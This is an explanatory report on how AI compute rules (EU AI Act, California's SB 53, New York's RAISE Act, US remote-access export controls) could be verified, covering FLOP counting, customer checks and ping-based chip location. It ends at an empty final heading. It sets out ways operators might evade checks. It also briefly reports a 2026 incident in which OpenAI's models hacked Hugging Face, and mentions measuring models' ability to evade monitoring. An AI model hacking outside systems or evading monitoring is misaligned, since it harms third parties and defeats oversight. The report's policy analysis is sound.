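# Automating the enforcement of AI compute rules: what machines can verify and where human inspection remains necessary

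## What compute rules require and how compliance is checked

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Both happen largely on AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which companies install by the thousand in a single building. The common unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

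Governments have begun to attach legal duties to such quantities. The operator, who runs the chips and must show compliance, may have to report a training run, keep chips inside one country or turn a customer away. The verifier, who checks the operator's claims, may be a regulator, a treaty body, another state or its agent. How much of this checking can be done by instruments and software depends first on what each rule requires.

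### Why compute attracts regulation

Compute is easier to regulate than training data, algorithms or finished models because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while the others are easily copied and shared. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, lists five properties that make compute a practical point of control: frontier AI requires it, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and a few companies hold most of it. Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

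Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. A verifier can therefore start counting new chips at a handful of factories, but counting the existing stock is harder. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but knowing the owner does not establish where each chip is. Large clusters use enough power and give off enough heat to show up on utility meters and in satellite images, though small ones may not.

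Compute is only a proxy for what regulators worry about. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to measure a fixed level of danger. A verifier can confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without learning whether the resulting model is safe.

### Four kinds of rule

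Reporting thresholds require developers to tell the authorities about training above a certain size. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose general-purpose model crosses or will cross that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still document their training compute and energy use. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses.

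Other rules limit where chips may go. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to define which chips are covered. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. A verifier has to establish that a chip is in a permitted place and stays in one for years after the sale. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to check end use and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

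A company that may not buy chips can often rent them, so other rules cover who may use the chips. These rules borrow "know your customer" checks from banking, where banks find out who owns a client and whether its stated business makes sense. Executive Order 14110 required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still treats cloud access as something BIS might regulate in future.

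Treaty caps and pauses have only been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, most of which rely on monitoring large concentrations of chips. Two would cap chip production. Seven call for on-site inspectors and four for verification mechanisms built into the chip, so even the drafters of ambitious schemes mostly expect to send people. A cap has also been proposed in domestic law. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which supports the California bill introduced in December 2026, explains that it would limit the share of their compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research and development. To enforce such a limit, a verifier would have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

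### Estimating a run from chip-hours

Thresholds and caps need an estimate of how much compute somebody used. Erben and colleagues give the standard formula based on hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

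Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. They run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

10^4 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 21.6 million chip-hours at about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP each. The total is above a 10^25 threshold but below a 10^26 one. At this pace, the operator passes 10^25 on the 29th day and would need more than nine months to reach 10^26.

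A verifier may be able to confirm the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation is less certain. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, which puts the total between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. This uncertainty doesn't affect the result here, because the range crosses neither threshold. With 4,000 chips, the range would be about 0.6 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25, and whether the operator had to report would depend on utilisation alone.

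### The steps of enforcement

Between a rule and a penalty lie seven steps, and machines can take over some of them far more easily than others.

| Step | What happens | What automating it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The operator reports its chips and training runs | Software compiles the report from usage logs |
| Measure | The verifier obtains evidence of its own | Meters, network devices or the chips themselves record activity |
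| Compare | The verifier sets the evidence against the declaration | A program computes the gap |
| Flag | The verifier marks a case as suspicious | A program raises a flag when the gap passes a preset limit |
| Investigate | The verifier looks for the cause | Software requests more logs or reruns part of the job |
| Decide | An authority rules on whether a violation occurred | A preset rule turns the flag into a finding |
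| Penalise | The authority fines the operator or withdraws access | The chips slow down or stop |

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip run declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, while the verifier estimates 3.1 × 10^25. A program can immediately calculate that the figures differ by a factor of about 3.5, but it is less clear whether that gap should be flagged. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates made by different methods can differ by a factor of two without dishonesty, and they would count a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This gap falls between the two. Someone has to decide in advance how large a gap the system will flag, and that choice determines which mistakes the system makes.

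A false alarm is a flag raised on lawful activity, and a miss is a violation that raises no flag. With the limit at twofold, a lawful operator may face an inquiry because its chips sat idle more than the verifier assumed. With the limit at tenfold, the operator in the example is not flagged, even though it has hidden more than two-thirds of its training compute. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only better evidence reduces both.

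Investigation is harder to automate because it often depends on facts that nobody planned to record. Software can do part of the reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI screen all code at high-risk organisations and pass on only findings relevant to compliance. The same scheme would station full-time human auditors at selected organisations, and inspectors would have to make sure that the screening ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

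Current European practice relies much more on dialogue. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. According to the European Commission, it nonetheless regards "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and keeps the formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle. The unit had 36 people when those powers arrived, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. With so few staff, automatic comparison of declarations would be useful even if a person still had to review every flag.

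In automatic detection, machines carry out the table's steps up to the flag, gathering and comparing the evidence, and people handle the rest of the case. In automatic enforcement, machines also carry out the later steps, including the penalty. Ansari describes one such design, offline licensing, in which a chip needs a periodically renewed cryptographic licence and drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. Avellar and Grunewald limit their export checks to detection and want an investigation to follow any suspicion. Nuclear inspection is similar. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

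The difference between automatic detection and automatic enforcement matters most when the machine is wrong. A false alarm that would only require an explanation from the operator under automatic detection can, under automatic enforcement, halt lawful work across a data centre before anyone has looked at the evidence. Whoever controls the licences also gains power over other people's chips, which is a serious objection where the chips belong to another state. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also sketch a milder arrangement in which the operator's own designated chips issue the licences, and the verifier sees each licence but cannot refuse it.

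### Declared and undeclared compute

So far the verifier has known which chips to examine. Baker and colleagues build their framework on the distinction between declared compute, which the operator has reported, and undeclared compute, which it has not. The verifier must confirm that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An operator can cheat on declared compute by lying about a run, or by describing it truthfully and hoping nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It can use undeclared compute by running an extra job on chips the verifier knows about, or by using chips the verifier doesn't know exist.

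A sensible violator picks the route least likely to be detected, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. This is a reason for caution about any single technical advance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes how to record all traffic in and out of a data centre so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs account for it. The method addresses false declarations and extra jobs on known chips, but does not cover hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

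To cover all four routes, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to be able to do the whole job if fully built. Three rest on devices:

- Security features inside the AI chip let it start only with approved software and sign a record of what it ran, using a secret key stored in the chip. Such a signed statement is an attestation.
- Network taps log a sample of the data passing between chips, which the verifier compares with the declared workload, the job the chips are supposed to be running.
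- Analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw, while separate trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, and they take advantage of the many witnesses to large projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A violator can respond by using a small, closely watched team, and automating AI research would make such a team easier to assemble.

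The work of devices and people overlaps. Intelligence agencies use intercepts and cyber operations as well as human sources. People must vet the designs of sensors and taps, oversee their manufacture and open a random sample of the sealed enclosures to look for tampering. The scheme covers the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and is not guaranteed to catch anything smaller.

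### What is in use today

The methods in regular use are mostly administrative. Governments license exports and receive reports of training compute. Cloud companies log chip-hours and power draw for billing and can suspend a customer's account. Inspectors visit some sites to check exported chips, a method that Avellar and Grunewald class as established. In a survey of 20 mechanisms, completed in April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

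Some methods have working components but are not yet in routine use for enforcement. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power and network records, but have not systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. A trusted server could time a chip's signed replies to estimate how far away the chip is. This would use security features that some chips already have, though Avellar and Grunewald list the method as new to export enforcement. Nvidia sells chips that can run a computation confidentially and attest to it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used this type of technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the technology to be hackable.

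The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. No functional prototype exists for tamper-resistant meters that count FLOP on the chip, or for a system that would let several governments jointly approve a training run. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and about four more years before enough of the world's chips carry them. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware verification between states. The optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it was impossible.

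## Counting compute: from chip-hours to a reported total

Data centres already record, for other purposes, most of the figures needed to calculate a compute total. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records which chips each job used and for how long. A billing system links those chip-hours to a paying account. A program can add them up every night for thousands of customers. It is harder to establish how many operations the chips performed in those hours, which model the work was used for and who controlled the account.

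### What software can count

The hardware formula, C = N × H × L × U, turns chip-hours into operations. Software can also start from the model. During training, each token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per parameter: two to run the model forward, and four to work out how the parameters should change. This gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

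6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A program can check the two counts against each other. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours on this model. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, those hours could have produced at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The other count is about 35% of that maximum, which is ordinary. A figure of 5% would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work, and 90% would suggest that hours were missing from the log. But both counts rely on the operator's own records, and an operator who falsifies them consistently will pass unless the verifier reruns part of the job.

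Chips have counters that record how busy their arithmetic units are, so an operator can log utilisation. A cloud provider that rents out whole machines may have no access to those counters, but it can still calculate the most compute a customer could have used. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Those 720,000 chip-hours can yield at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The provider can therefore say, without looking at the customer's work, that this rental alone did not produce a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Automatic reporting is most reliable for clearing the many small customers in this way, so that people can look at the few large ones.

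*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed log that would let AI companies report their compute use more fully. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. Entries for research jobs would also point to the code and datasets used and to any further jobs started, and entries for inference jobs would record whether the outputs feed into training. Software would convert hours on different chips into H100-equivalent hours and add them up. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

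Dean and Larsen's scheme is meant to verify compliance with a more ambitious rule than a reporting threshold, one that requires a company to reduce the share of its compute used to make its models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. Anthropic has taken a smaller step on its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

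A cloud provider could fill in only part of such a log, because it has the chip type, the hours and the account, but usually not the model or the data. Its records are most useful as a check on the developer's. If a developer declares 5 million chip-hours of training while its providers billed it for 20 million, a program can flag the discrepancy immediately. The discrepancy may be innocent, since the developer could have used the other 15 million hours to serve customers, but the provider's bill doesn't show whether it did.

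### What the laws count

The table gives the main counting rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Line | What goes into the count | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | Training in all its stages before release | The model's provider | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations per model | The original run and later modifications | The developer, with most duties reserved for those with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
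| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations per model | Operations used in training | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million points of processing performance | Chips made available to customers based in China and certain other countries | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider may argue that it is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the Act's recitals, the count covers activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

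The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because the definition names integer operations, a developer can't leave out computation done in whole numbers. Operations aren't weighted by precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that based coverage on the cost of training, but the governor negotiated amendments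 that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test.

Even a correct compute count settles only whether a model falls under a law, not which events its developer has to report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that the incident was reportable under the EU's rules but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen its law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

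### Where the count gets difficult

Developers rarely train a model in a single job. Each job loads a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and writes a new one. Software can give every file a digital fingerprint and add up the compute used by the jobs along the chain. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer turns it into two products, spending 3 × 10^24 on each. Both products total 1.1 × 10^25, over the EU's threshold, although the developer used only 1.4 × 10^25 in all. The compute is easy to measure here, but if a run goes wrong and the engineers go back to last week's checkpoint, somebody has to decide whether the lost week counts.

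**Several sites or several firms.** A developer that trains across its own data centres can combine their logs. If it rents from three cloud providers and uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each, no single provider has records showing that the run passed 10^25. The three providers can close this measurement gap by reporting to one verifier under a common customer identity. Joint projects between firms also raise a question of definition. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute the developer itself used. On a literal reading, two unrelated companies could each put 6 × 10^25 operations into a shared model, taking it past 10^26, and neither would meet the definition.

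Developers can train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Generating text takes only the forward pass, so a model with P parameters uses about 2 × P × D FLOP to write D tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which hardly affects a 10^25 total. But developers often generate far more text than they keep. If the developer keeps only a tenth, it has to generate ten trillion tokens to get the same dataset, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether the compute used for rejected text counts depends on how the total is defined. Compute is also harder to measure when the developer buys the text from another company, because the invoice is for tokens and the developer may not know how large the model was.

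In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. Training the student may take little compute, and software can count that compute exactly. How much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's total is purely a question of definition. If all of it is added, every small model distilled from a 10^26-operation model becomes a frontier model. If none is added, a very capable student can have a very low total. New York's original bill counted a student of a frontier model as a frontier model itself once the student's training cost more than $5 million.

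In **reinforcement learning**, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the wrong answer unless the developer counts generation and updating separately. Counting chip-hours still works, but only if the jobs are labelled correctly in the log. The attempts are technically inference, and a scheduler may file them with tests of the finished model or everyday company use. Dean and Larsen put all three under "internal inference" and then have to separate the work that improves capabilities from the rest. They propose that AI classifiers and people do the sorting together, but acknowledge that a crisp definition is difficult. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement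 learning, which settles part of the question.

**Fine-tuning someone else's model.** The new developer can measure the compute it adds, but may not know how much the original developer used. The law also has to specify when responsibility passes to the new developer. The Commission's guidelines set this point at one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the new developer cannot find out the original figure and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the guidelines use one third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The fraction is arbitrary, but a program can apply it. However, a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a good deal, and the one-third test does not account for that.

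### Customers abroad and customers in disguise

The newest of the four rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), counts capacity instead of operations. It narrows a gap in export controls that for years let Chinese companies lawfully rent restricted American chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud.

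The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). Officials decide licence applications case by case, so supply above that threshold is not banned outright.

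TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Because the rating multiplies operations by bit length, it is the same for 8-bit work, in which the chip does twice as many operations of half the length. Running 760 H100s continuously for a year at 40% utilisation would yield about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the EU's threshold for a single model. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at that rate would take more than ten years. A customer below the limit could still do serious work, such as fine-tuning or serving a finished model.

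For software, this is the easiest of the four rules to apply. The provider needs a list of its chips and their ratings, but not their utilisation. The definitions are less simple, because chips in separate buildings count together if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the capacity for these customers separate from everyone else's.

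The total also depends on whether the rule counts different customers' chips together. The rule's preamble refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If unrelated customers count together, eight of them renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold. The firm identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as issues for industry to raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

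An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers, depends on how the chips are used, which an inventory cannot show, so the provider has to find out what the customer is doing with them. The rule also covers a change of customers after the chips arrive, so a single check at the time of sale is not enough. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

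Shell companies can also defeat the count. Suppose a Chinese developer sets up three companies in three countries, and each rents 300 H100s from the same data centre. Together they hold 900 chips, well over the limit, but the provider's software shows three foreign customers with no connection to China. The definition covers this case because it is based on the ultimate parent, but applying it requires finding out who owns each company.

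Know-your-customer checks are the usual answer. The provider collects registration papers, traces the company's ultimate owners and compares the names with official lists. Software can match the names and detect when supposedly separate customers pay from one bank account, log in from the same addresses or pass the same model files between them. It cannot determine whether a director listed in a company register actually runs the company or is lending a name for a fee, so people have to phone, ask for documents and sometimes refuse the business.

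The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot protect itself by choosing not to check. Similar checks already appeared in a January 2026 rule that made chips rated below 21,000 TPP eligible for case-by-case export to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). One condition in the Federal Register text is that the final recipient screen its own users and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, so the American government depends on a company in China to check who is logging in.

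### Whether the count still finds the right models

Even an exact compute total may no longer identify the models that matter. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold in California and New York, and perfect metering of every chip would only have confirmed this.

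The low figure includes reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The models did need less compute, and Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. One commenter in the same thread guesses that training efficiency will triple in 2026. With a gain of that size, a model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26, which would bring its developer down to the threshold without any loss of capability.

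A model's capabilities depend on the method of training as well as the amount. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies use different datasets to measure loss, and the index scores come from different test configurations, so comparisons between them are rough.

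These figures are evidence against any limit that counts only pretraining compute, and Kaplan warns that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence against a total that includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identified a different gap early. Companies can improve results by letting a finished model "reason" for longer over each question, and none of the three model thresholds includes that compute because it is used after training.

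Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient models again. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favour their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is much narrower, at least for most of Anthropic's models. It also shows how little outsiders know about these totals while developers keep them private, which is a reason to require reports.

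A revenue test like California's partly addresses Sacks's concern, because a legislature could lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and still spare start-ups the heavier duties. But those duties would also not apply to a small company that had built a dangerous model cheaply, and more companies will be able to do that as algorithms improve.

The case for keeping a threshold is that compute is still the best early sign of which developers need attention. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The records already exist, and a regulator can rule out most of the industry without examining any systems. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His statement about 10^26 covers only "most" Claude models, and a reply in the forum thread notes that the largest ones may have used more.

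This defence is persuasive for compute as a first filter, but much less so for compute as a fixed legal boundary. A filter can be cheap and rough if something else follows it, such as tests of what the model can do. Kaplan's own proposal relies on such tests and on measures of how well a model can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does. A filter also needs regular adjustment. The Commission can already change the EU's threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

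The problem is more serious for a treaty cap, because the rule is a limit on the compute count. As algorithms improve, the verifier would have to keep lowering the cap and tracking ever smaller groups of chips just to restrict the same level of AI capability.

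## Locating chips by network delay and by inspection

Tracking a group of chips requires knowing where each one is, and chips are easy to move. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A verifier can check a chip's location by timing a message to it or by sending someone to look at it.

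### From a reply time to a distance

Ping-based location verification works out how far away a chip can be from the time it takes to answer a message. One check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that it has never sent before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
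3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip, and not some other machine, produced the reply.
4. The server converts the time between challenge and reply into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time because an operator could otherwise record a reply, move the chip and play the recording back.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the speed of a signal in optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip accounts for at most 100 km of distance:

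D = 100 × t

where D is the maximum distance in kilometres and t is the round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is some 2,600 km from Singapore, because the signal alone would need 26 milliseconds to get there and back. It can't be on Hainan either, the nearest large part of China, which is about 2,000 km away. The reply therefore shows that the chip is outside China, but not that it is in Singapore, because the 800 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra.

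Light travels more slowly in glass, so a radio or satellite link can be faster than fibre. A cautious verifier can therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. This raises the limit in the example from 800 km to 1,200 km, which still excludes China.

### Why delay works in one direction only

Network delay tends to overstate a chip's distance because the chip needs time to sign, routers hold packets in queues, and cables rarely run straight. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. A round trip on that route takes at least 110 milliseconds, so the measurement would show only that the chip was within 11,050 km of the server.

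An operator can make a chip seem farther away by holding back its reply, but can't make it seem nearer than the physical limit allows. This makes the method useful against smuggling, because someone who has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen needs it to seem close to Singapore. A relay in Singapore doesn't help, since it still has to fetch the signature from Shenzhen.

A slow reply, however, proves very little. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds to reach the Singapore server, the chip may be in China, or it may be across the street on a congested line. The method lets a cooperative operator prove that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which IAPS treats as a much easier problem than finding a chip whose whereabouts are unknown. To find such a chip, the delay to each of several servers is used to draw a circle around that server, and the chip's estimated location is the area where the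 circles overlap. The estimate can be off by about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and on how well the servers cover the region.

This range matters near borders. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul can rule Qingdao out only if it receives a reply in under 6 milliseconds, or under 4 if the verifier assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Unless the verifier had a server very close to the chip, it could not tell whether the chip was in Poland or Russia.

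The speed used to convert delay into distance also determines which mistakes the system makes. IAPS tested the idea on real ping times and expects that chips near a server will often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to prove they are nearby. If the verifier flags every such chip, it will accuse many lawful operators. It can make tighter estimates by using the usual delays in a region, but an operator with a private line faster than the public internet could then appear closer than it is. A faster line cannot cause this error when the verifier calculates distances from the speed of light, which no signal can exceed.

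### Keeping the key in the chip

The timing argument holds only if the signing key has never left the chip. Anyone who obtained a copy could use another machine in Singapore to answer the challenges while the chip worked in another country. The signature would be genuine and the delay short, so the check would pass.

Chip makers store these keys so that software cannot read them, but a smuggler has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Nvidia's confidential-computing features hold the keys, and Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design these features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

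How much this matters depends on the opponent. IAPS distinguishes companies that are unlikely to risk being caught, such as large American technology firms, from front companies that will spend money to cheat but want to stay hidden, and from states that will spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A ping is probably enough to deter most of the first group and many of the second. For a treaty between rival states, IAPS would want hardware or software with provable security. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that even a software method that can be fooled is a strong and cheap deterrent for big data centres, because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips.

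Tee and Happel propose doing without the key. No two chips are exactly alike, and small differences affect the order in which parts of a chip finish a task. Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records when each one reaches it. The resulting list of numbers is the chip's fingerprint. A random number, the seed, determines which units race and how long each one waits, so a new seed gives a new fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. After the sale, a server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

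The program was tested on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the register, and the other two were checked against it. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Running the check twice and keeping the better match raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The method did well at telling 24 chips apart, but the experiment did not test whether it can locate one. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. Moving a chip from Singapore to Hong Kong adds at least 26 milliseconds to the round trip, which is less than 1% of the running time. To detect the move, the running time would have to vary by well under 1%, and an operator who made the program run 1% faster could hide it. Tee and Happel list consistent timing and resistance to such speed-ups as requirements, and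 leave the security of the method to future work.

The researchers also don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes of temperature, or how many fingerprints a register of a million chips would need. A check cannot reuse a seed, because the operator would have the old answer on file. At eight runs per seed, recording enough seeds for a weekly check over five years would take about 100 minutes per chip. Chips that customers already own have no recorded fingerprint, so somebody would have to visit them to record one, or trust the operator to do it.

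### Comparing inspections with electronic methods

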